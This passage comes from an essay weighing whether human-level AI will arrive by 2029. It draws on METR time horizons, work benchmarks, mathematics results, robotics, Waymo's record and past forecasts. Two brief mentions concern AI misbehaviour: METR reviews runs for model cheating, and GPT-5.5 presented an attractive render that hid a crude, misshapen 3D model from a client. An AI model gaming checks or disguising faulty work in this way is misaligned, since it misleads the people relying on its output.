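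The philosophers John Searle and Ned Block argued decades ago that even a perfect performance would prove little, since a machine might produce the right words without understanding them. Block imagined a machine that stored a sensible reply to every possible conversation and looked up each answer. It would pass, though it plainly would not think. But nobody could build it, because there are far too many possible two-hour conversations to store. A real system has to work out its replies, and this becomes harder to do without general ability as the questions get longer and more varied. Segersven and Henttonen add that talking like a member of a community ordinarily takes years of living in it, so critics who dismiss fluent conversation as surface mimicry underrate how much it requires.

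This is why the bet's two-hour interviews matter. After Goostman, Kurzweil wrote that the test remained the right measure of human-level intelligence "with the right rules". If three well-chosen judges each spent eight hours setting puzzles, teaching games and arguing, and still took the computer for a person, it would be hard to maintain that it had only learned to sound like one. But they would not have seen it do a job, and AGI in Kurzweil's sense is about doing work.

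Other researchers want to broaden the comparison or drop it. In *Turing-like tests for language and vision demonstrate a narrowing gap*, Zhang, Pavarino and colleagues (2026) ran 72,191 tests with 1,916 human judges on six tasks, including conversation, captioning pictures and estimating colors. *Beyond the Turing Test* (2026), from CHIA, a research center at the University of Cambridge, describes an article in *Science* against judging AI by whether it can imitate, match or replace a human.

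We would learn even less from a computer failing the bet's test than from one passing it. A computer might fail because it explained tax law too well, answered a chemistry question too quickly or refused to lie about being human.

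## Can machines do any mental task an educated person can?

Kurzweil's 2024 wording calls for AI that can perform any cognitive task an educated human can. A machine that talks like a person may still fall short of this because it can't do a person's job. The evidence from 2026 is mixed. In November, a mathematician working with AI proved the Riemann hypothesis, which had been open for 167 years. A few months earlier, one of the strongest public models could not make a one-minute animated advertisement good enough for a tree-care company.

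### How METR times a model

People who think AI is close to matching human work often cite METR's time horizons. Kwa, West and colleagues at METR introduced the measure in March 2025. A model's 50% time horizon is how long people typically take to do the tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing.

METR begins by timing people. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, it hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, who have about five years' experience on average, and asks them to finish each task as fast as they can. It takes the geometric mean of the successful times, so a task that one person finishes in an hour and another in four hours counts as a two-hour task. A model then attempts every task six times with the same instructions. Software scores the attempts, and reviewers look for runs in which the model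 cheated. Finally METR fits a logistic curve, which can be written like this, to the model's success rate p on tasks of length t:

p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

The number β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and h is the time horizon. When t equals h, the curve gives a success rate of one half whatever β is.

The horizon measures how hard a task is, and models usually finish a two-hour task several times faster than a person would. A model with a two-hour horizon does not have an even chance at every two-hour task. METR originally measured GPT-5's horizon at about two and a quarter hours. Of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 completed about a third every time, failed about a third every time, and had mixed results on the rest.

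METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives these horizons for models released in 2025:

| Model | Released | 50% time horizon | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February | 1 hour | 0.5 to 1.8 hours |
| o3 | April | 2 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 | August | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |

These figures use a set of tasks that METR revised in January 2026. The revision raised GPT-5's horizon by 55% although the model had not changed, so the level depends a good deal on which tasks METR picks. METR was also running out of hard tasks. It had 31 that would take a person eight hours or more, and had timed people on only five of them. By May 2026 it was warning that any horizon above 16 hours was unreliable.

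In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported results on a harder set of tasks in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Public models now have time horizons of up to 27 hours on tasks with checkable answers, and the horizon doubles about every 3.6 months. Faisal (2026) pointed out in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that METR estimated most of the human completion times for the new tasks too.

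### Extending the trend to the end of 2029

Kurzweil's deadline falls a little over 37 months after METR's November report. At one doubling every 3.6 months, that leaves time for 10.4 doublings, which multiply the horizon by about 1,300. METR has also published slower rates for earlier periods, and they give very different answers:

| Doubling time | Period METR measured | Horizon at the end of 2029 | In full-time work |
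|---|---|---|---|
| 3.6 months | reported in November 2026 | about 36,000 hours | 18 years |
| 4.3 months | models since 2023 | about 11,000 hours | 5 to 6 years |
| 6.4 months | 2019 to 2025 | about 1,500 hours | 9 months |

Even at the slowest rate, a model working by itself would have a 50% chance of completing a task that takes a person most of a year. Still, the table is only weak evidence that Kurzweil will be right with room to spare.

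Errors in the human timings are a minor problem. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalyzed the data and found that the doubling time moved by less than 10% in every variation he tested. The time horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but at the current pace an error that large would shift any forecast date by about four months.

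The larger problem is that nearly all of METR's tasks come from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR found similar exponential growth in other fields but at different levels, and it expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to differ by several orders of magnitude. A model might have a horizon of days in programming and minutes in something else. METR's tasks also have answers that software can check. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found faster progress mainly in programming and mathematics, where software can also check answers, and warned that other work may not have sped up as much.

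Even a model with a long 50% horizon may be reliable only on much shorter tasks. If β is 1 and the 50% horizon is 27 hours, the curve gives 90% success on three-hour tasks and 99% only on tasks of about 16 minutes. METR has not measured 99% horizons, because that would take a great many very short tasks. But its 50% and 80% horizons have grown at similar rates, and it expects the same at higher success rates. If so, 99% reliability at a given task length would arrive about two years after 50%. That delay would make a 2029 forecast harder to meet, but not impossible.

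The measure means little for the longest tasks in the table, because METR counts only work that people cannot simply divide among themselves, and no company will pay one person to work on a test question for 18 years.

Data from inside AI companies suggest that the horizon is much shorter in everyday use. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) used figures that OpenAI and Google published about their own work. At an 80% success rate, models could handle tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. Estimates in the style of METR's chart were 33 and 41 times as long, respectively, for the same models. Naam derived those estimates from Epoch AI's index of test scores, not from METR's own measurements, so the exact ratios are doubtful. Staff may also ask for things that nobody could do, which would lower the success rate at every length. But OpenAI said that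 its models do worse on its employees' tasks than on METR's original tasks, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026).

### Two tests of ordinary paid work

OpenAI's GDPval, released in September 2025, tests AI on paid work beyond software. It covers 44 occupations, including lawyers, nurses and film editors. Experienced professionals wrote 1,320 tasks based on their own work, and each requires a finished product such as a legal brief or a care plan. Experts from the same occupation compare the model's product with a professional's, without knowing which is which, and pick the better one or call a tie.

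The Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, and the data company Scale AI released the Remote Labor Index the following month. Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index* describes 240 projects from 23 kinds of freelance work, including architecture, game development and video animation. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* reports that 358 freelancers supplied them. The projects average about 25 hours of work and $600 each. Human graders compare the AI's product with the one a client paid for, and the score is the share of projects on which the AI's product is at least as good.

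| | GDPval | Remote Labor Index |
|---|---|---|
| Typical product | documents, spreadsheets, presentations | 3D models, animations, audio, drawings, web apps |
| Graders | experts in the occupation, who do not know which product is the AI's | human evaluators using the professional's product as the standard |
| Best model in the first results, 2025 | Claude Opus 4.1, 47.6% | Manus, 2.5% |
| GPT-5.2 | 70.9% | 2.5% |
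| Later result | GPT-5.4, 83% (March 2026) | Claude Fable 5, 15.8% (July 2026) |

GPT-5.2 therefore matched or beat professionals on more than two-thirds of GDPval's tasks but on only one in forty of the other test's. Both tests count a model as successful when graders think its work is at least as good as a person's, so the gap comes mostly from the kinds of tasks. GDPval consists mainly of tasks that call for something a language model can write. The other test includes freelance work such as making a 3D model, which requires operating professional graphics software, looking at the result and fixing it. AI agents are still weak at using such programs.

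A freelance project can also fail because of one bad part. In one architecture job, the client wanted a floor plan with measurements, several furniture layouts and realistic pictures of a new bathroom. If a project has 20 requirements and an agent meets each one 95% of the time, it meets all of them only 36% of the time. If it meets each one 99% of the time, it meets all of them 82% of the time. Small gains in reliability can therefore produce sudden jumps in this kind of score.

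The score has jumped. UNU's *Beyond the Hype* lists first results of 2.5% for Manus, 2.1% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 1.7% for GPT-5. By July 2026, the scores were 6.3% for GPT-5.5, 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 15.8% for Claude Fable 5, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. If the odds of success kept growing at the same rate, the best agent would match the professional on nine projects in ten by the end of 2027. But part of the rise came from a one-time improvement in the setup, in which the testers gave each agent up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional programs and a second agent to criticize its work.

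METR's time-horizon curve depends on tasks getting harder for a model as they take people longer. On the Remote Labor Index, however, models were no less successful on projects that had taken the professional longer. Models took minutes to finish some digital art that would take a person hours, but they could not transcribe music or playtest a real-time game, which a skilled person can do quickly.

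Neither test covers a whole job. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?*, expect progress on both to go along with real usefulness. But the tasks are well defined and self-contained, so Brand and Burnham would not treat even a very high score as evidence that AI could do the professions from start to finish. In a real job, someone has to find out what the client wants before there is a brief to follow.

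### Mathematics

Mathematics is the strongest case of machines surpassing experts. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released results on 372 open problems from most broad areas of mathematics. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) report in *On mass-produced math* that 63% are full solutions and another 27% settle special cases. The 372 include 90 of the top 500 problems in one AI-made ranking, and at least three results are of the standard that wins a Fields Medal, the subject's best-known prize. Computer-checked proofs accompany 42% of the results. Each result took about three hours of ordinary computing on ChatGPT's professional plan and cost very roughly $100 to $1,000.

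On 20 November, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic proved the Riemann hypothesis with internal Claude models. The hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859, concerns the zeros of a function that governs how the primes are distributed. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, djbinder (2026) ranked open problems by how often papers mention them and found that mathematicians and AI had resolved 32 of the top 100 in the previous six months. That is more than they resolved from 1992 to 2025, when the most in any one year was four.

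Only 21% of OpenAI's results were counterexamples, which a skeptic might say take more patience than insight to find. Among the 300 most-mentioned problems, djbinder found that counterexamples made up a fifth of AI's results, compared with a quarter of people's over the past decade.

Roman Sauer described something closer to insight in Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026). His favorite trick is to replace a geometric space with an object from a different branch of mathematics, and he had used it in a few unexpected places. OpenAI's model used it to solve two problems that he thought "could not be farther apart". Winfield had called that kind of transfer elusive in 2014, but in mathematics, at least, AI now does it at the level of leading researchers.

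These results show that AI can do mental work that no educated person could do alone, but they are weaker evidence about office work than their difficulty suggests. OpenAI posed about 4,000 problems and fully solved roughly 6% of them. That is a remarkable success in mathematics, because failed attempts use up only computing time and a proof checker can reject bad proofs. The same success rate would be unacceptable in payroll. Although payroll is far easier than the Riemann hypothesis, an employer needs nearly every payslip to be correct, and no proof checker will catch a misread contract.

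### What the strongest models still fail at

Models are still most visibly weak at long projects without a clear measure of success. METR asked models to design new tests of AI for its own researchers, who scored the designs and found none good enough to use. Claude Opus 5.5 came closest, with a rating of "borderline above the bar". That is fast progress, since every model had been "clearly below" the bar a year earlier. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. METR's Matt Putz said that such tasks are much harder to study and measure, so nobody has a reliable growth rate to extend to 2029.

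METR's evaluations of individual models are consistent with this. In June, METR (2026) gave Claude Mythos 5 an open-ended research task, and the model chose poorly which measures of success to pursue and which information to put first. METR thought the model probably could not fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks. After testing a successor, Claude Mythos 5.2, in September, METR (2026) called it a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on verifiable tasks, but still thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research.

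OpenAI's own account is similar. In September, its *Research acceleration* (2026) announced that the company had built an "automated research intern", which carries out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the priorities and judge which results are worth following up. OpenAI wants to build an automated researcher by March 2028. If it succeeds, and the skill carries over to other kinds of work, machines could overcome this weakness before Kurzweil's deadline.

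Learning on the job is harder to assess. After six months, a bookkeeper knows which supplier always sends the wrong invoice and which manager prefers a phone call to an email. METR compares its tasks to work for a new hire or freelancer with little background, and warns that an eight-hour horizon does not mean a system can do what an experienced employee does in eight hours. Most AI systems do not change their internal settings as they work. They rely on written notes and on whatever files and conversations they can read, which may be enough to keep track of a supplier's invoice errors. GDPval and the Remote Labor Index do not measure learning on the job, because every task starts afresh. Missing background may partly explain the poor results on employees' own requests at OpenAI and Google, but so may vague instructions or harder tasks.

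Unreliable work is harmful when a supervisor cannot see the fault. For the bathroom job, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to make an attractive picture of what was actually a crude, misshapen 3D model. A client who looked only at the picture would have been pleased. AI doesn't yet catch such faults well either. The Center for AI Safety built an automated judge and adjusted it to agree with human graders on earlier models, but it then passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while people had passed 6.3%. Mathematicians were better protected against such faults, but within four days of OpenAI's release, three proofs had been withdrawn and 14 others had needed repairs.

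### Why "any task" is so hard to satisfy

Kurzweil's wording requires AI to do *any* cognitive task that an educated human can, so one kind of ordinary work that people can do and the system can't is enough to make the claim false, however well the system does elsewhere. A system that could do nine tenths of these tasks would still fall short. Critics can also choose the task after they have seen what the system is bad at. By contrast, a single success is enough to show that AI can do something too hard for people, and mathematics has provided dozens.

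The number of tasks a machine would have to do depends on who the educated person is. If the wording covers everything that at least one educated person can do, it includes transcribing an orchestral score, drafting a patent and reading a brain scan, and no one person could do them all. A narrower reading covers only what a typical graduate could do, or could learn to do in a few months. That would exclude transcribing an orchestral score but include playtesting a video game. Kurzweil's remark that matching the best poets is a higher bar fits the narrower reading. His more recent talk of expertise in thousands of fields is closer to the broader one.

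On the narrower reading, a fair test would still have the system spend a month in each of many desk jobs, with supervisors comparing it to educated newcomers. A neutral panel would have to draw the jobs at random after the system was finished. The system's mistakes would also have to be no more frequent or serious than the newcomers'.

Even a perfect result would leave some doubt. A system that could do only 90% of the jobs on the list would have about a 4% chance of passing 30 random ones in a row. Passing 100 in a row would make it very likely that the system could do more than 97% of them. Nobody can test every task, so the most anyone could show by the end of 2029 is that a system passed a long series of such jobs and that determined critics could not find an ordinary one it failed. That would be enough to say the prediction's wording had been met. A near-perfect score on the Remote Labor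 Index would be good supporting evidence, and a near-perfect score on GDPval would be somewhat weaker evidence, but neither benchmark tests whether a system can do the same job for a month.

Showing that the forecast had failed would be easier. Suppose that in December 2029 the best system, with good tools and a generous budget, still needs a person to choose its next step in a month-long project that an ordinary graduate could run alone. If repeated tests confirm this, the AGI wording of the forecast is false, no matter how many theorems the system has proved.

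## Can robots do physical tasks as well as people?

Kurzweil's 2024 definition of AGI leaves out physical work, but the 2014 headline was about robots. A robot that surpassed people at everything would have to reason, cook, clean and mend pipes better than they do. So far, robots match people at a few physical tasks, mostly moving themselves or simple goods from one place to another. They are far behind at work that needs skilled hands.

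### Why easy things are hard for machines

Hans Moravec, whose hardware forecasts resembled Kurzweil's, observed in the 1980s that computers could match adults at checkers or intelligence tests far more easily than a one-year-old at seeing and moving. Roboticists call this Moravec's paradox. His explanation was that natural selection has refined sight, balance and grip in animals for hundreds of millions of years, so people use these skills without noticing any effort. Abstract reasoning is recent, so it feels difficult. How hard a task feels to people is therefore a poor guide to how much computation it needs.

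Moravec's explanation doesn't show which physical skills machines will acquire first. Rivière and Denain (2026), in *Where Autonomy Works*, an assessment for Epoch AI, point to how much error a task tolerates. A robot crossing a room can be ten centimeters off course without harm, but a hand reaching for a glass will miss it if it is ten centimeters off. Handling objects also involves contact forces, and skills that robots learn in simulation carry over to the real world less reliably when they involve touching things.

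Data is another obstacle. Chatbots learned from text that people had already written, but nobody has kept a comparable record of how hard fingers press when they peel an egg. A language model can also attempt thousands of math problems at once and discard the failures, while a robot has to practice in real time, and someone has to replace the eggs it uses. A robot can't undo some of its mistakes, such as overcooking pasta, and it may injure someone if it falls over.

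### How general-purpose robots learn

Most factory robots don't learn. A welding arm repeats one programmed movement on thousands of car frames. Newer robots run "foundation models", which companies train on broad data and then adjust for particular tasks, much as AI companies build chatbots. According to Rivière and Denain, every leading company working on the hardest household and factory tasks uses such a model.

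Many of these are vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. In April 2026 the American start-up Physical Intelligence released one called π0.7. According to The Decoder's *Physical Intelligence shows robot model with LLM-like generalization, flaws included*, it combines an open Google language model that has four billion parameters with a smaller network that has 860 million and generates the movements.

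Such models learn to move largely by imitation. A person steers the robot by remote control, often by moving a second copy of it or wearing a virtual-reality headset. The roboticist Benjie Holson, quoted in Brooks's *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* (2025), describes people recording an activity of 10 to 30 seconds hundreds of times, after which a network learns to mimic the recordings. Because plain imitation also copies the operator's mistakes, Physical Intelligence gave π0.7 extra information during training, including how well each attempt had gone and pictures of intermediate goals. This let the company train on clumsy and failed attempts, and engineers can still prompt the model to perform the task well.

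Other companies rely on other kinds of data. 1X starts from a model that generates video and derives the robot's movements from that video. SkildAI trains on enormous numbers of simulations with many different robot bodies. Tesla and Figure, which make humanoid robots, favor videos of people doing chores. Video is much easier to collect than remote-controlled demonstrations, but it doesn't record force or touch.

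There is good evidence that broad training helps robots. The Toyota Research Institute compared a broadly trained model with models each trained on a single task, in 1,800 real trials and 47,000 simulated ones. The broad model did as well or better on nearly every task. But it needed fine-tuning for those tasks, so the experiment is weak evidence that a robot could do a new job without preparation.

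### What robots do without help

In February 2026, Rivière and Denain graded the best robot of any shape on each of 14 tasks. Robots had reached commercial or pilot use on only four. Three of those are mainly navigation: carrying a passenger through a building, delivering food, and inspecting things underwater. The fourth is picking varied goods in a warehouse. In tests, robots could also sort parcels, fold basic laundry and tidy a bedroom reasonably well. On the other seven tasks, including cooking, cleaning a kitchen and assembling furniture, they had done only parts of the job or done it badly.

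The success rates come from very different settings:

| Task | Robot and setting | Success | Speed | Human help and limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Picking warehouse goods | Amazon's Vulcan, in an area without people | over 99%, by roboticists' estimates for such systems | close to human | calls a person in rare cases |
| Folding towels | DYNA Robotics, in a commercial laundry | 99% of more than 200,000 towels accepted | about 60% of human speed in a napkin test | uniform items only |
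| Folding clothes | Physical Intelligence | 95% for T-shirts and shorts, 75% for harder items | a fifth of human speed, or a tenth or less for jeans | shirts must already be buttoned |
| Sorting parcels | Figure's humanoid, in an unedited one-hour demonstration | about 95% | a quarter of human speed | no test with other kinds of parcel |
| Taking out trash | Loki Robotics, on campuses and in offices for six months | little public data | a tenth of human speed | remote operators handled many unusual cases, and the robot cannot close the bag |

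Rivière and Denain think that speed is not the main barrier, because a robot can work 20 hours a day. At a third of human speed, it would do the work a person does in nearly seven hours, but at a tenth it would do only two hours' worth. That would matter to a factory, but it might not matter to a household that leaves the robot folding laundry while everyone is out.

Robots have more trouble with new places and objects. Physical Intelligence acknowledges that developers typically design impressive demonstrations for one environment, often using data from the same scene. Its own tests in unfamiliar homes are therefore more informative than most. An earlier model, π0.5, was trained on data from about 104 homes and then put away objects and made beds in homes outside that data, though it often failed on the first try. According to Physical Intelligence's *π0.7* (2026), the newer model could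 use unfamiliar kitchen appliances and fold laundry on a type of robot for which the company had no folding data.

Robots may still need a lot of human help with physical tasks. In one early test with an air fryer, π0.7 succeeded 5% of the time. Its developers spent about half an hour improving their explanation of the task, and success rose to 95%, BusinessGhana reports. The robot could evidently make the movements already, which is a good sign for transfer. But most people who buy a robot to cook dinner won't know how to coach it, and each new appliance may need another half hour of coaching.

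The widely quoted figure that robots succeed at 12% of household tasks comes from a simulation. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) described these as "real household tasks" and contrasted the figure with 89.4% in software simulations. eWeek's *Humanoid Robot Hype Meets an 88% Household Task Fail Rate* traces the lower figure to BEHAVIOR-1K, a benchmark of 1,000 household activities on which the top team completed 12.4% of tasks in full. The full name that Stanford HAI gives for BEHAVIOR includes the word "Virtual". The two scores therefore show that robots do much worse on whole chores than on short movements, but they don't measure how much performance drops in a real home.

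Sales and shipments are an even poorer guide to ability. Amazon has deployed more than a million robots, most of which have little autonomy. One company that supplies robots running Physical Intelligence's models still has a remote team that intervenes. Brooks (2026) writes in *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* that every humanoid company's plan for robots in customers' homes involved a person operating them remotely. Such a robot may be useful, but it relies partly on the operator's skill.

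### Driving

Driving is the physical task with the most data, and on city streets machines do it more safely than people. Waymo, Google's robotaxi company, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. It compares the crashes it must report to the US road safety regulator with police records of human crashes in the same cities. Its cars were in 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, 82% fewer than the 3.77 for human drivers. Crashes that killed or seriously injured someone were 95% less frequent.

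The analysis is Waymo's own, but it uses public reports that other researchers can check. Its most debatable step is raising the human figure to allow for the estimated 32% of injury crashes that nobody reports to the police. Without that adjustment, Waymo would still have about three-quarters fewer injury crashes than human drivers. The human average also includes drunk and exhausted drivers, so a careful, sober person would be harder to beat. Still, this is strong evidence that a machine can do a demanding physical task more safely than the average person.

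The comparison covers only surface streets. On 11 November 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways, calling them "an imminent hazard to public safety". According to ABC News' *Waymo driverless cars barred from California freeways following series of troubling incidents* (2026), three cars had entered an active construction zone on Highway 101. Another had tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic on Interstate 280. Waymo then restricted its freeway driving in other states too. To return to the California freeways, it must show that its cars can detect and respond to construction zones and emergency vehicles.

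Waymo had already tried to fix the problem. It stopped using freeways in May after several cars drove into sections closed for construction, and *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again* (Holt, 2026) reported their return in July. Planetizen's *Waymos are off of highways — again. But why?* (2026) notes that people had expected freeways to be the easiest roads for driverless cars. Most freeway driving is simple, with no pedestrians or cross traffic. But a crew may close a lane overnight, or a patrol car may weave across the road to slow traffic, and a driver has to interpret this at high speed.

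Paoletto (2026) reports in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* that none of the incidents that led to the ban caused a collision or an injury, so a crash rate would not have included them even if Waymo's comparison had covered freeways. This partly supports Marcus's argument about rare events, although Waymo's low overall crash rate shows that a machine doesn't have to handle every unusual situation well to be safer on average.

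Machines that share software can also fail together, whereas a confused human driver blocks one lane. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo's cars reached more than 7,000 dark traffic signals. The cars can treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask a remote worker to confirm. Requests piled up, and waiting cars blocked intersections. Brooks adds that Waymo pays gig workers around $20 for small jobs a taxi driver would do, such as closing a door that a passenger left open.

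### Brooks against the humanoids

Rodney Brooks has made the most detailed case that today's humanoid robots will not learn to use their hands well. He began building humanoids at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in 1992 and founded one of the companies behind the Roomba vacuum cleaner. His current company makes wheeled warehouse robots and has competed with humanoid firms for investors, so he has a financial interest in the outcome.

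Brooks's 2025 essay disputes the hope that a network will become dexterous if it is trained on enough video of human hands. Networks did learn speech recognition and image labeling from large amounts of data, but he argues that engineers had first worked out how to capture the right signal. Speech systems, for example, usually learn from sound processed with methods that telephone engineers developed to preserve whatever a listener needs to understand the words. Nobody has a comparable way to record, store and play back touch.

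People rely heavily on touch to handle objects. A human hand has about 17,000 sensors for light pressure, around 1,000 of them in each fingertip. Brooks describes two videos from a Swedish laboratory in which a woman takes a match from a box and lights it. In the first, she takes seven seconds. In the second, after an anesthetic has numbed her fingertips, she drops matches, fumbles and takes about four times as long. Brooks also thinks developers are teaching robots the wrong thing. Their networks learn to choose each movement based on what the sensors register at that instant, whereas people seem to follow a plan and use touch to adjust it.

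The match experiment shows that losing touch hampers someone who learned with it, but it doesn't rule out a machine learning another way, with cameras and motor sensors. One reader made that objection under the essay, and another pointed out that skeptics had similarly argued that machines could not master language without experiencing the things words describe. Kapor made much the same argument against Kurzweil, and language models have gone a long way toward refuting it. The comparison is weaker on data, though, because the internet already held vast amounts of text but has no similar record of what hands do and feel.

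Holson, who works with Brooks, proposed a "Robot Olympics" of everyday tasks that an eight-year-old can do. In December 2025, Physical Intelligence announced that its latest model, after extra training, had solved a series of difficult manipulation challenges, including turning a key, which Holson had called "a crazy hard precision skill". The company needed less than nine hours of new recordings for most tasks. Rivière and Denain put the average success rate on the company's Olympic tasks at about 52%, and found no evidence that the robot could open other locks. The robots learned more without humanlike touch than Brooks's argument would suggest, but they were still far less reliable than a child.

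Brooks also worries about safety. A walking robot balances by pumping energy into its legs, and a robot twice as tall, with the same proportions, has eight times the mass. If a walking robot falls, its limbs can strike someone hard, so he advises people to stay at least three meters away. A commenter who appeared to speak for the humanoid maker Agility Robotics answered that factories can keep robots and workers apart for now, and called 24 months a conservative estimate for a robot that can safely leave its enclosure in an industrial setting. Brooks was not convinced that the estimate was conservative.

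### How Brooks scores himself

On 1 January 2018, Brooks published a list of dated predictions, which he has reviewed every year since. Most say that something will happen "no earlier than" a given year. In the middle of 2026, Brooks, in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, settled some of them ahead of time:

| What Brooks predicted in 2018 | No earlier than | His position in mid-2026 |
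|---|---|---|
| Driverless taxis in 50 of the 100 biggest US cities | 2028 | correct, called early |
| A robot that helps elderly people with several tasks, such as washing and getting out of bed | 2028 | correct, called early |
| Robots in use that carry a parcel from the vehicle to inside the front door | 2028 | correct, called early |
| Generally available dexterous robot hands | 2030 | open |
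| An expensive robot that can get around almost any US home | 2030 | open, but no laboratory demonstration yet |
| A driverless taxi service in a major US city that picks up and drops off anywhere within an area | 2032 | open |

In January 2026, Brooks judged that his predictions had held up "pretty well" and that he had been slightly too optimistic. His record deserves respect because he made the predictions when many people expected much faster progress. But "no earlier than" predictions come true whenever a technology is late, and Brooks himself decides whether his have come true. He counts the last one in the table as open, even though Waymo already sells rides without a driver in the car, because remote workers sometimes help. That is defensible if "driverless" means without any human help, but a passenger would say the service arrived at least six years before his earliest date.

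This matters for his newer forecast, that the dexterity of robots in use will remain "pathetic" compared with human hands beyond 2036. He expects it to improve, perhaps markedly, but still to deserve that word. Without a test fixed in advance, he could reasonably say he was right even if robots became useful in many kitchens. The evidence supports his timing better for the next three years than for the next ten. Even industry leaders have tried to lower expectations. At a humanoid robot summit in December 2025, Cosima du Pasquier, whose company works on robots' sense of touch, said the field had "a very, very big hill to climb" (Fortune, 2025).

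### Robots and the 2029 date

Kurzweil is not known to have predicted that robots would be better than people at every task by 2029. His 1999 chapter on 2029 came closest, and the 2014 headline resembled that chapter more than the interview it reported.

Expert forecasts give little support to that stronger version. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) used a definition of AGI that covers only non-physical work. In spring 2026, the median expert expected such AI in 2050, assuming it arrives this century. A robot better than people at everything would also have to do physical work, so it could hardly arrive earlier. The experts answered before the summer's advances in mathematics and might now choose an earlier year, but they would have to move their forecast two decades earlier to match Kurzweil's.

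The best argument that robots will match people much sooner is that AI could soon do robotics research itself, as *AI 2027* predicts it will do AI research. Better simulators and control software might then come quickly, but companies would still have to build capable hands, test full-size machines around people, and manufacture enough of them to gather experience in ordinary homes. With about three years left, the chance that robots will surpass people at every physical task by the end of 2029 looks like a few percent at most.

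Robots will probably succeed at much narrower tasks by 2029, especially in warehouses, laundries and other places that companies can arrange around them. A better sign of general ability would be a robot that could cook competently in any kitchen, an item on Marcus's 2022 list. In February 2026, Rivière and Denain found that no general-purpose robot had made a pasta dish or a salad.

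## How earlier dated predictions turned out

People have been predicting dates for human-level AI since the 1950s. Most of the dates in the famous predictions have passed, and nearly all of those predictions were too early. That counts against 2029 less than it seems, because people remember bold predictions that failed better than cautious forecasts. Kurzweil's own record is more informative. His 1999 book made more than a hundred predictions each for 2009 and 2019, and volunteers have graded both sets.

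### Predictions made between 1958 and 1993

Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, who wrote some of the first AI programs, made the first of these predictions, which was about chess. The table gives the best-known claims, most of them as quoted by The Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions (2026), an anonymous website.

| Made in | Forecaster | What would exist | Due | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1958 | Simon and Newell | a computer as world chess champion | 1968 | a computer beat the champion in 1997 |
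| 1965 | Simon | machines able to do "any work a man can do" | 1985 | still not true |
| 1965 | I. J. Good | an "ultraintelligent machine", more probably than not | 2000 | did not happen |
| 1967 | Marvin Minsky | the problem of creating AI "substantially solved" | within a generation, so about 1997 | did not happen |
| 1970 | Minsky, as Life magazine quoted him | a machine with an average person's general intelligence | 1973 to 1978 | did not happen |
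| 1988 | Hans Moravec | computers with humanlike abilities | about 2010 | did not happen |
| 1993 | Vernor Vinge | the means to create superhuman intelligence | 2005 to 2030 | open |

Only Simon and Newell's chess prediction has come true, and it took 39 years instead of ten. Simon's 1965 prediction, now 41 years overdue, covered physical work as well as office work, so it is closer to the surveys' full automation of labor than to Kurzweil's AGI.

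The other claims are harder to judge than the table suggests. Good, a statistician, said only that his machine would more likely than not be built by the date he gave. Someone who gives events a 55% chance should expect to be wrong nearly half the time, so one miss doesn't show that Good's estimate was unreasonable. Minsky's prediction is hard to check because there is no agreed test for "substantially solved." The Life quotation, the most extreme claim in the table, comes from an article by the journalist Brad Darrach, and Minsky disputed its accuracy.

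A 1995 interview in Wired, kept in Elon University's database of old predictions, paraphrases Moravec as expecting robots as smart as people by 2040. That was thirty years later than the date he had given in 1988. Part of the difference may be that the 1988 claim was about computers and the later one was about robots.

The prediction by Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, could still come true, although the Archive lists it as false because he wrote "within thirty years" in 1993. In the same essay he said he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030, which gives him a year longer than Kurzweil.

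The Archive lists failed and open predictions but no successes, and its grading is harsh. The list includes Andrew Ng's 2016 remark that AI could probably soon automate any mental task that takes a person less than a second, which has held up fairly well. It also lists Kurzweil as predicting that computers would routinely pass the Turing test in 2019, although his book gave the date as 2029.

A more recent forecast was right about the method but wrong about the timing. Shakirov (2016), in *Review of state-of-the-arts in artificial intelligence*, argued that human-level AI was reasonably likely within five to ten years. He relied on perplexity, which measures how well a program predicts the next word in a text. A perplexity of 27 means the program does as well as if it were choosing evenly among 27 words, so lower is better. A program that contradicts itself or ignores common sense is giving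 too much probability to the wrong words, so Shakirov concluded that one with low enough perplexity would have to write coherent stories and answer questions sensibly.

Chatbots came about in roughly that way, but he thought it quite probable in 2016, and it took until the early 2020s. He also expected human-level reasoning about three years after the first neural chatbots, or around 2018. His ten-year deadline passed in 2026, when Chen and colleagues were arguing in Nature that human-level AI already existed and others disputed this.

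### Predictions that machines would never do it

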